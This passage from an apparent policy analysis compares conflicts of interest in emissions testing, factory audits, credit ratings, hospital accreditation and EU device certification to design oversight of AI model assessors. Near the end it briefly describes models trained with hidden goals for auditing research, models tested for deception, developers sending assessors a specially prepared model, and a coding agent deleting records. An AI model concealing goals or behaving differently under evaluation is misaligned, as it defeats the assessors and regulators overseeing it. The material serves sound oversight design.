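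A new competitor raised a car's chance of passing at the existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firms rejected about half as many dirty cars. They started passing more cars at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently to build a reputation for easy tests. Air monitors in these areas recorded about 20% more pollution after the new firm arrived. Some of that may have come from extra traffic, since the government mostly added firms where the number of cars had grown.

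Most of the damage came when an area went from one firm to two. That would explain the small effect in New York, where garages already had so many rivals that one more made little difference. Barahona and colleagues recommend one firm per area, chosen by public tender, and argued in April 2026 that this was the only solution. The abstract of *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, another version of the paper, calls a single firm "effective" but no longer says it is the only solution.

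AI has few assessors, so if developers choose among them, licensing a second assessor for a given kind of test could do more harm than licensing a tenth. But a single private assessor would be hard to check or replace. Barahona and colleagues propose instead keeping several firms and assigning each driver to one of them. Drivers could switch only by paying a tax or by trading places with someone else. A regulator of AI assessors would not need trading, because it would be assigning only a handful of developers and could hear each objection itself.

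### Credit ratings and factory audits

Unlike an emissions test, which produces a number, an AI assessment often requires judgement. Credit ratings also require judgement, and the companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch as a third large agency alongside Moody's and Standard & Poor's. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary of the study, ratings rose and gave investors less accurate information as competition increased.

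*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two other studies that come closer to isolating the client's influence. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency paid by issuers and from one paid by investors. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged bundled debts more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency evidently had the skill to rate the debts more accurately.

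Factory audits show a similar pattern. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when an auditor had been to the same factory before. Neither result is conclusive, because suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the second visit. Researchers can rule out such explanations with an experiment that assigns the type of audit at random.

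### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its most polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. For the plants in the experiment, private auditors visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing an inaccurate report. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

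Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average, which was too little for many auditors to have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 of 473 plants at random and changed four things:

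- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
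- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges measured a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors in advance.

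Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. They reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80% and reduced auditors' understatement of pollution by about 70%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particle readings just inside the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

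Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the weight of extreme readings.

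The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. The regulator had issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Plants seem to have cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. An AI regulator that receives honest reports and never acts on them should expect developers to change very little.

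Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, including the value of cleaner water and air in Gujarat.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing them separately would have required several groups, and 473 plants were too few for that. So a government that adopts only the central fund or only the repeat checks cannot count on getting Gujarat's results.

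The parts probably depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency helps auditors win business even when someone checks a few readings. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets plants negotiate the fee, the fee may not cover the work. Without repeat checks, an auditor can take the higher fee, skip the measurements and perhaps accept an extra payment from the plant.

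The data give some clues about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in that system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus worked, although another change affecting the same plants at that time could also explain the jump. The repeat checks may also have had an effect. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately when a college had recently checked one of their plants, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

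The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors and the colleges that check them might learn to collude. Gujarat also had an advantage that AI regulators lack, since two competent teams that sample the same chimney a week apart should get similar readings. Teams that test a model for deception may disagree for legitimate reasons even when both are competent, and a bonus for agreement could then discourage the better team from reporting what the other missed.

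### Rules on how the client pays

A law can forbid fees that depend on the result. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit-rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront, which makes it harder to withhold the fee after a bad rating. Such a ban costs little and is worth adopting, but it doesn't remove the largest incentive. In the calculation above, the whole $2.4 million comes from contracts in later years, and the developer pays nothing extra for a favourable report.

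Paying assessors for each danger they find can discourage good assessment. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model of AI companies and auditors. In the model, companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how carefully to behave. A company with a good auditor behaves safely, so the auditor finds nothing and earns nothing, and soon nobody wants to pay for good auditing tools. The paper recommends paying auditors for every audit unless evidence emerges that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

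Their warning about bounties is convincing, but their recommendation needs more care because somebody has to discover what the auditor missed, and Bova et al. acknowledge that the government would need a strong capacity to monitor the market. Their main results also assume 50 AI companies. With ten, which is closer to the number at the frontier, the benefit of paying auditors this way was weaker.

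Fixed fees stop developers from hiring whoever offers the least work for the lowest price. Gujarat's auditors had been selling audits for less than the measurements cost. But if the client still chooses the assessor, a fixed fee can make things worse, because firms have to compete in some other way. New York's new garages competed by passing cars. Chile's inspection firms also charged fixed prices, which were set in a public tender.

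Caroline Siegel-Singh has suggested that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. With a pool, a developer can't delay payment to an assessor it dislikes. But if the developer still chooses which assessor the pool pays, the assessor has the same reason to please the developer as before.

### Rotation

Mandatory rotation limits how long an assessor can work for one client. In the calculation, a three-year limit reduces the profit at stake from $2.4 million to $1.44 million. The next assessor can also see what the last one missed, which may be the greater benefit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported rotation for company auditors when Congress rewrote the rules in 2002, but it did not adopt rotation.

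Gujarat already had a three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for the same plant when auditors there were falsifying 29% of readings. An auditor who has to give up one client still wants other plants to hire it, and a reputation for leniency helps. Rotation also loses knowledge. A new team might need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models, and with only two or three qualified assessors, each would soon return to a former client. Rotating the individuals who lead the work is less disruptive than rotating the whole firm, and it addresses the familiarity that Short, Toffel and Hugill observed.

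### Independent assignment

The United States nearly tried assignment for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate passed Al Franken and Roger Wicker's amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. A board under the SEC would have picked the agency that gave each complex debt product its first rating. Issuers could still have bought more ratings from agencies they preferred. In the final law, Congress replaced the plan with an instruction to study it. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never set up the board.

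Franken and Wicker's amendment left issuers free to seek a second opinion. Under a similar AI law, a developer with a bad report could do the same and advertise the better one. Only the assigned assessor's report should therefore count for legal purposes, and if the developer commissions another, the law should require publication of both. The amendment's fate shows that opponents can defeat assignment by turning it into a study, without winning the argument.

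In Gujarat the researchers could assign auditors at random because one auditor could do much the same work as another. Choosing at random from all assessors would be reckless for a test of biological-weapons knowledge. The regulator would have to draw from assessors who are qualified for that test and have no ties to the developer, and there might be only two. A developer could object to an assessor for a stated reason, such as the assessor's work for a competitor, and the regulator would decide. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. Three years looks sensible for audits of a developer's safety framework, as long as the developer cannot end the assignment early.

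Assignment also removes the reward for good work. An assessor that receives the same share of jobs whatever it does has little reason to work hard, especially if its fee is fixed. In Gujarat, repeat checks and the accuracy bonus addressed this problem. A regulator of AI assessors could give more work to those whose findings prove accurate, so that assessors would compete for the regulator's approval.

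### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes to replace developers' choice of certifier with compulsory liability insurance. The insurer would have to judge how risky a developer is before setting a premium, and it would lose money if it underestimated the risk. An insurer that hired METR or SecureBio to examine a developer would therefore want to know about any problems they found. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that insurers also gain from reducing risk after they sell a policy, since they pay no claim for an accident they prevent. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and monitor how customers drive.

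Insurance is the only one of these remedies in which whoever picks the assessor pays for the assessor's mistakes. But it is hard to get the insurer to see and care about the whole risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot tell which models their customers run, how customers govern them or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. An AI insurer would need assessments before it could write a policy, so insurance depends on the same small group of assessors it is supposed to discipline.

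Policy limits are a more serious problem because they reduce an insurer's incentive to pay for assessments. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. The insurer would rationally refuse to spend $5 million on an assessment that removed the danger completely, even though the public would gain ten times that amount.

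Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers itself. Developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training would have to join, and the government would charge each one according to its risk. This would cover larger losses, because a state can pay more than a private insurer can. Trout accepts that the plan doesn't help with existential risks, since no government could pay for those either. The government would also need its own judgement of each developer's risk to set the price, so this plan also depends on capable assessors.

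Insurance therefore seems most useful for ordinary losses, such as when a coding agent deletes a customer's records, where claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn from them. For rare disasters, insurance can give a second party a financial reason to read the assessor's report, but a public body should still choose the assessor.

### Gifts, jobs and access

Each remedy leaves some way for a developer to reward a friendly assessor:

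| Remedy | What it takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees that depend on the result | Extra pay for a pass, or a refund after a fail | The hope of another contract |
| Fixed fees | Audits too cheap to include the work | Competition through leniency, if the developer chooses |
| Common fund | The developer's control over payment | The same competition, if the developer chooses |
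| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | The wish to attract the next client, and the cost of starting again |
| Independent assignment | The developer's power to hire and dismiss | Bribes and job offers, and little reward for good work |
| Mandatory insurance | A chooser who loses nothing if the assessor is wrong | Damage above the policy limit, and poor information about risk |

Job offers are probably the most serious of these for AI, because developers pay so much more than assessors can. If an evaluator earning $300,000 a year hopes for a $1 million job at the developer, a friendly report that raised the chance of getting it by only five percentage points would add $140,000 to the evaluator's expected pay over four years. This gain doesn't depend on the assessor's own fees and penalties. California's rule against seeking a job with the client ends when the audit does, so it barely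 reduces the temptation. Extending the ban for a year or two after the audit would reduce it more, but would also make assessors' jobs less attractive to people who might want to move on.

Developers can also reward assessors with access to their models. Where the law gives assessors no right to that access, a developer can punish a critical report by refusing the next request. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's registration law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". METR's experience shows that changing who pays does nothing to remove this pressure.

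### An assessor that takes no fees

METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include TED's funding initiative, the Audacious Project, along with the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individual donors. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Even its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for which three people spent six days at OpenAI's premises, was unpaid, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

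METR's donation policy has become stricter. Barnes, of METR, once wrote that the organisation was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and did not supply half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction.

By the calculation at the start of this section, METR has no profit at stake when it criticises OpenAI. But it still depends on AI companies, which decide whether to give it access and provide large amounts of free model use for both research and evaluations. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reported.

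For a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR offered each company a "silent exit option", which presumably meant that the company could withdraw without public notice. METR was unusually frank about the reason, explaining in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the need for good working relationships influenced this design. METR also removed some details that supported its main conclusions without marking each removal in the text. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, though METR told them it was not asking for their approval.

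None of this shows that METR softened its conclusions. But if METR has to design its work around developers' goodwill even though it takes no money from them, moving fees into a common fund will not make other assessors independent either. A legal right of access would help METR more than a levy would. The fund could also buy model use at the normal price, or the law could require developers to supply it for any recognised assessment, so that assessors would not depend on free use that a developer can withdraw.

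Donations also create ties. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders, and the institute chose METR to review its July testing accident. The funding may be small, and METR has published a conflict-of-interest policy, but the tie is another reason for the supervising regulator to appoint such reviewers.

Donations also probably could not pay for legally required assessments. Donors can change their priorities, and they tend to support work on the dangers that interest them. Barnes wrote that hiring was METR's main constraint, because it competes for staff with the companies it assesses, whose pay keeps rising. If every large developer needed an assessment every six months, as the FRONTIER Act would require, somebody would have to guarantee funding for years ahead.

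### California's November 2026 advice

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations from four experts he had convened in September: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News. The testing requirement would create a market for audits, whereas California's current laws only regulate them.

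The panel recommended full licensing but advised the state only to "consider" having officials assign evaluations to auditors, CalMatters reported. Even that is a notable step for Hadfield, whose plan for regulatory markets left the choice to AI companies.

The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service meant to widen access to AI, rather than to the auditors or their supervisor, so it would not make auditors more independent of their clients. The surcharge also depends on companies continuing to pay auditors' fees, even if the state ends up choosing the auditors.

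Under a charge on audit fees, a developer that buys a more thorough audit also pays more tax. At an assumed rate of 10%, a $4 million audit would cost an extra $400,000, and a developer that cut the audit in half would save $200,000 in tax as well as $2 million in fees. The state could avoid this by fixing the scope of each audit. It could also base the charge on a developer's revenue or computing use, so that a more thorough audit wouldn't increase the tax.

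The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills to carry them out once they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and during the campaign he supported funding for CalCompute. If the legislature adopts the surcharge but leaves assigning auditors for further study, audits in California will cost more and developers will still choose their auditors.

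## Checking private assessors' work

Fines and lost licences deter lenient assessors only if the supervising regulator catches some of them. Final reports seldom help, because a careless assessor and a careful one who found nothing wrong both report that the developer passed. The regulator has to check how the assessor worked, or find out independently what problems the assessor could have found.

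### Ways to find a bad assessment

| Tool | What the regulator does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File review | Reads the assessor's notes, test logs and letters | Lies the client told the assessor |
| Watching an assessment | Sends observers along with the assessor | Shortcuts the assessor takes only when alone |
| Repeat check | Has someone else assess the same subject without seeing the first result | Mistakes that both assessors make |
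| Planted defect | Gives the assessor a subject with a fault the regulator already knows about | Faults unlike the planted one |
| Published performance data | Compares assessors on figures such as how often they refuse a certificate | Differences between their clients |

File review is usually the cheapest way to check an assessor's work. If an assessor put 2,000 test questions to a model, an inspector could pick 50 of the answers and grade them again.

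Planting a defect lets the regulator check an assessor's work against a known answer. Reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and The Daily Telegraph tried this in 2012. They invented a hip implant, modelled on a type that manufacturers had withdrawn because it harmed patients, and found a European notified body willing to approve it.

### Repeat surveys of American hospitals

American hospitals offer the longest record of repeat checks. To be paid by Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can ask state inspectors to survey it, or pay a private accreditor that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has approved. In fiscal 2021, 82% of hospitals used a private accreditor, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The largest accreditor, the nonprofit Joint Commission,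 accredited 2,922 of them.

Since 1972, Congress has required the government to check the Joint Commission's hospital surveys. CMS chose a sample of accredited hospitals, and state inspectors carried out a full survey of each within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then looked at the serious deficiencies in the state's report, those that substantially limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care or that endanger patients. If the accreditor had reported nothing comparable to even one of these, CMS counted the whole survey as a miss. The disparity rate is the number of misses divided by the number of repeat surveys.

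In fiscal 2019, accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency at 42 of 99 hospitals, a disparity rate of 42%. The next year's rate was 45%, based on the 40 hospitals surveyed before the pandemic stopped the repeat surveys in March 2020. CMS has published no later rates from such surveys.

The disparity rate is easy to misread, because CMS divides by all the surveys, including those where the state found nothing serious for the accreditor to miss. The last column below divides by the defective cases only:

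| Fiscal 2019 | Repeat surveys | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Misses among defective cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

When home health agencies and hospitals had serious defects, accreditors missed at least some of them equally often in both. The official measure still made accreditors look five times better at surveying home health agencies, because it mostly reflects how many defects the state found. A regulator of AI assessors should publish both this measure and how often assessors miss serious defects when there are some to find. Otherwise, an assessor whose clients have few serious defects will look more skilled than it is.

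### Criticisms of the disparity rate

The rule is all or nothing, so an accreditor that found four of a hospital's five serious deficiencies scored the same as one that found none. In fiscal 2020 the Joint Commission's disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals was 100%, although it had reported some of the problems the state found at all five hospitals in the sample.

Hospitals can also change in 60 days. A fire door may break after the accreditor leaves, or a hospital may fix a problem before the state arrives. Accreditors and hospitals often raise this objection, and it is fair, but hospitals would have to deteriorate remarkably fast for it to explain the misses at 42 of 48 defective hospitals.

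Samples for individual accreditors were tiny. DNV, the second-largest hospital accreditor, had a rate of 67% in fiscal 2020 because it missed something at six of nine hospitals. With so few cases, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. CMS published no rate for samples of fewer than five.

Many of the missed problems were with buildings, including sprinklers and fire barriers. Over fiscal 2019 and 2020 together, accreditors missed a serious building problem at 27% of hospitals and a serious health and safety problem at 25%, with some hospitals counted in both groups. An accreditor with good nurses on its survey teams but no fire engineer would rightly score badly on this measure, because the federal conditions cover buildings as well as health and safety.

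The measure's most basic weakness is that it treats the state's findings as the truth. It ignores any serious deficiency that the accreditor found and the state missed. Hospital groups that work in several states told CMS that state agencies are inconsistent with one another, so part of the disparity may come from the state inspectors. To distinguish the accreditors' errors from the state inspectors' errors, CMS would have needed to send a third team to some hospitals or plant a defect.

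For several years CMS also used performance data, which were a worse measure of accreditors' work than the disparity rate. The data covered tasks such as sending letters on time and keeping a database up to date. Average scores ranged from 85% to 99% while repeat surveys kept finding that accreditors had missed serious problems. CMS retired the measures in 2020 and acknowledged that they were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors surveyed hospitals. England's building regulator made a similar mistake with some of its 43 indicators.

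Even figures about results can mislead. In fiscal 2021 the Joint Commission denied accreditation to 4 hospitals in 913 surveys, and DNV to 13 in 167. DNV's denial rate was about 18 times as high, but the rates are a poor comparison of strictness because a quarter of DNV's surveys were first surveys, compared with 4% of the Joint Commission's, and any serious deficiency in a first survey means an automatic denial. CMS has also found accreditors recording serious deficiencies as minor ones, which keeps denials down.

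### Whether patients do worse at accredited hospitals

If private accreditors miss so much, the hospitals they accredit might be more dangerous. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues tested this in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (BMJ, 2018). They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had surveyed, using the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients who had one of 15 common medical or six common surgical conditions.

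Among medical patients, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-surveyed ones, a difference that did not meet the strict significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Among surgical patients, 2.4% died at both kinds of hospital. Accredited hospitals had a slightly lower readmission rate for medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated state-surveyed hospitals slightly higher (3.4 stars against 3.2). Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than patients at hospitals accredited by other organizations.

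Hospitals chose between private accreditation and a state survey, so the two groups differed from the start. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, such as size, but a hospital that pays for accreditation may also be better managed in ways that no database records. The study also had no group of uninspected hospitals, so private and state surveys might be equally useful, or both might have almost no effect on whether patients survive. A blocked fire exit also rarely affects 30-day death rates, because most hospitals never have a serious fire.

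The study is decent evidence that letting hospitals choose a private accreditor has not caused many extra deaths among older patients. It is much less reassuring about rare disasters, which are the main reason for assessing frontier AI models.

### What became of the 2024 proposal

In February 2024 CMS proposed stricter rules for accreditors, partly in response to a 2017 Wall Street Journal article about their performance and their consulting businesses. The final rule, CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), came out on 16 June 2026 and takes effect a year later. It affects nine accreditors, four of which sell consulting to the organisations they accredit.

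An accreditor will no longer be able to sell consulting to a hospital before its first survey, in the 12 months before its next one, or in response to a complaint the accreditor received. Different staff must do the consulting, and surveyors may not advertise it. Nobody may take part in surveying a hospital if they or a close relative have worked for it or held a financial interest in it within two years. CMS had recently come across two cases in which a surveyor also worked for a facility that the same accreditor was accrediting.

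However, accreditors can still sell consulting to their own clients for the first 24 months of the usual 36-month cycle. CMS argues that hospitals will use early advice to make lasting improvements, and late advice only to prepare for the inspection. That is reasonable, but an accreditor that earned consulting fees last year and hopes to earn more next year still has a reason to keep the hospital happy during the inspection in between. The EU's AI Act is stricter and bars notified bodies from any consulting that might compromise their judgement.

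The rule also abolishes the repeat surveys. CMS had proposed to keep them and add direct observation, in which government surveyors watch the accreditor at work. Most of the ten comments on this part of the proposal asked CMS to drop the repeat surveys as inaccurate and burdensome, and it agreed. Hospitals had good reason to dislike the surveys. They had to host two full inspections within 60 days, and if the state found a serious deficiency, the hospital lost its accredited status with Medicare until it complied.

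Direct observation comes with a new measure, the process disparity rate, which is the percentage of federal conditions that the accreditor should have examined but did not. If observers find that it examined 75 out of 100, its rate is 25%. An accreditor that examined every condition but missed every problem would score 0%, because the rate does not measure whether the accreditor found problems.

Watching assessors work does reveal why they miss things. In a pilot of 30 surveys in 2018 and 2019, observers saw accreditors stick to a timetable when a problem needed more investigation, rely on yes-or-no checklists, and accept the staff's word without looking at documents. Some spent so long briefing managers that they ran short of time for inspection. A repeat survey could have found a broken sprinkler they overlooked, but it would not have revealed the habit that led them to miss it. CMS would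 have learned more by keeping both methods, as it first intended.

Assessors may also do better work than usual when observed. Under the rule, observers should arrive unannounced, but CMS expects to have to relax this because the two teams need to coordinate their travel. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their strongest teams to observed surveys, and was reassured when it rarely saw the same surveyors twice. That eases that particular worry, but an ordinary surveyor can still work harder when observed.

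State inspectors will continue to investigate complaints about accredited hospitals. They found 1,210 serious deficiencies this way in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. But these investigations only cover hospitals where somebody reported a problem, so they cannot be used to calculate how often accreditors miss serious deficiencies.

### Sanctions that a regulator can use

According to CMS, disparity rates have been above an acceptable level for most kinds of provider since fiscal 2000. For most of that time, CMS had a reasonable way to find poor work but could do little about it short of withdrawing an accreditor's approval. It responded to bad scores with conversations and letters.

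Under the new rule, an accreditor with an unacceptable score has 10 business days to submit a correction plan, which CMS can publish. If CMS publishes it, hospitals can read it when choosing an accreditor, although some may prefer one known for missing problems. CMS can also put an accreditor's programme under formal review or approve it for less than the six-year maximum. In 2020, it approved the Joint Commission's hospital programme for only two years.

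A regulator can't easily threaten to withdraw approval from an accreditor that dominates its field. If the Joint Commission lost its approval, more than 2,900 hospitals would need another accreditor or a state inspector, and state agencies give low priority to new applicants that could use an accreditor instead. An AI regulator with only a few licensed assessors would have the same difficulty with the FRONTIER Act's mandatory revocations. A published correction plan, by contrast, leaves no client without an assessor.

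### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

For medical devices, the EU concentrated on who may be an assessor. It did so after a fraud by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time French inspectors discovered this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. PIP's founder later went to prison.

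PIP had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that it had chosen and paid. TÜV Rheinland checked the company's quality system and visited the factory eight times in about ten years, always by appointment. It did not test implants or inspect purchase records. A German patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

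PIP deceived its assessor, so leniency was at most part of the problem. A regulator reviewing TÜV Rheinland's file would probably have found nothing wrong. One surprise visit to the storeroom, or a laboratory test of one implant bought from a clinic, could have exposed the fraud. An AI developer could similarly deceive an assessor by sending it a specially prepared version of a model, and testing the version that customers use is the equivalent check.

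In 2013 the EU told notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and it changed how countries appoint them. Until then each country had designated its own, and a manufacturer could use one from anywhere in the EU. A lenient authority could therefore let bad devices onto the market in every member state. Since 2013, experts from the European Commission and other countries have joined the national authority in assessing each notified body. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 tightened the requirements further and made every notified body apply again for designation.

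The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 early in the 2010s to fewer than 60 before the new regulation applied. Only about 20 were designated under it when it took effect in May 2021. Some of the others had failed the joint assessments or given up, some were still waiting, and Britain's had left the EU system with Brexit. Meanwhile, the regulation required new certificates for thousands of devices already on sale. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates.

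In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, because hospitals might otherwise have lost products they relied on. There were about 50 notified bodies by 2025. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly by ending the five-year limit on certificates.

Joint assessment is a good way to deal with a lenient national authority, and American states that license AI assessors could borrow it. The EU's mistake was to make every assessor requalify at the same time as it gave them far more work. It is hard to say how much safer the devices became, because the EU has no equivalent of the disparity rate for notified bodies. A strict entry test shows that an organisation could do good work on the day of the test, but a regulator still needs a way to check its work afterwards.

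### How many repeat checks a regulator needs

Suppose an assessor misses a serious defect 20% of the time. If the regulator repeats one assessment of a defective subject, it has a 20% chance of seeing a miss. Across *n* such checks, the chance that it sees only good work is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that it sees at least one miss is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Repeat checks of defective cases | Chance of seeing a miss if the assessor misses 20% | Chance if it misses 5% |
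|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 14 | 96% | 51% |

A regulator that makes three checks has about a 50% chance of finding no misses. It needs 14 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Those 14 cases must all involve a serious defect, and the regulator cannot know in advance which subjects have one. If half of all subjects do, as at the hospitals in fiscal 2019, a random repeat check has a 10% chance of revealing a miss, so the regulator needs 29 checks. If a tenth do, as with home health agencies, it needs 149.

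One miss doesn't prove much either. A good assessor that misses only 5% of defects has a 51% chance of at least one miss in 14 checks. To tell the two assessors apart, the regulator could check 27 defective cases and act if it found four or more misses. It would then catch the poor assessor 82% of the time and wrongly accuse the good one 4% of the time. These figures assume that the second assessor is always right.

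CMS could reach roughly such numbers for the Joint Commission, since it did 88 repeat surveys of hospitals the commission accredits in fiscal 2019, but not for the commission's smaller rivals. The checkers in Gujarat also had plenty of cases, because the state had hundreds of plants.

### When there are only a few developers

Suppose five AI developers each need an assessment every six months, as the FRONTIER Act would require, and three assessors share the work equally. Each assessor would complete between three and four assessments a year. If half the subjects have a serious defect and the regulator repeats every assessment, it would take more than eight years to collect 14 defective cases per assessor. By then the assessor would have different staff and be testing very different models. The cases would also come from the same five developers, so an assessor that misunderstood one developer's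 systems might make the same mistake every time.

Random sampling therefore cannot measure how good an AI assessor is. The regulator can instead create test cases by planting defects. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something close to this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, did not.

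A regulator could commission 15 or 20 such models, some with a hidden fault and some without, and give them to every assessor over a year or two. It could test audits the same way, using company records that include a few false entries. Each assessor would face the same cases, so the scores would be comparable, and the models without faults would expose assessors that report a problem every time to be safe. The main difficulty is making the tests realistic, because an artificial fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and assessors who recognise a planted case will take extra care. Mixing planted material into real assessments would help, but the developer would have to cooperate and not tell the assessor.

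The regulator can also check a small sample of each assessment. One evaluation may include thousands of model answers, and one audit hundreds of records. If an assessor graded 2,000 answers, the regulator can learn a good deal about how carefully the assessor graded them by having 100 graded again. Experts would still have to review the plan of the assessment, because regrading doesn't show whether the assessor asked the right questions.

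For the most dangerous models, the regulator can have two assessors each carry out the full assessment every time. The purpose would be to catch defects in the model, regardless of what the results show about the assessors. If each assessor misses 20% of serious defects and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same defect only 4% of the time. If they use the same tests and have the same blind spots, the figure could stay close to 20%, so the second assessor should choose its own methods. This is affordable with only a handful of developers, though it would never be for hospitals because there are so many.

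Finally, the regulator should reopen the assessment file after any serious incident to see whether the assessor looked for the problem and what it found. Serious incidents are too rare and come too late to be the main check, but they let the regulator check an assessor's work against a real problem instead of an invented one.

### Who checks the public evaluator

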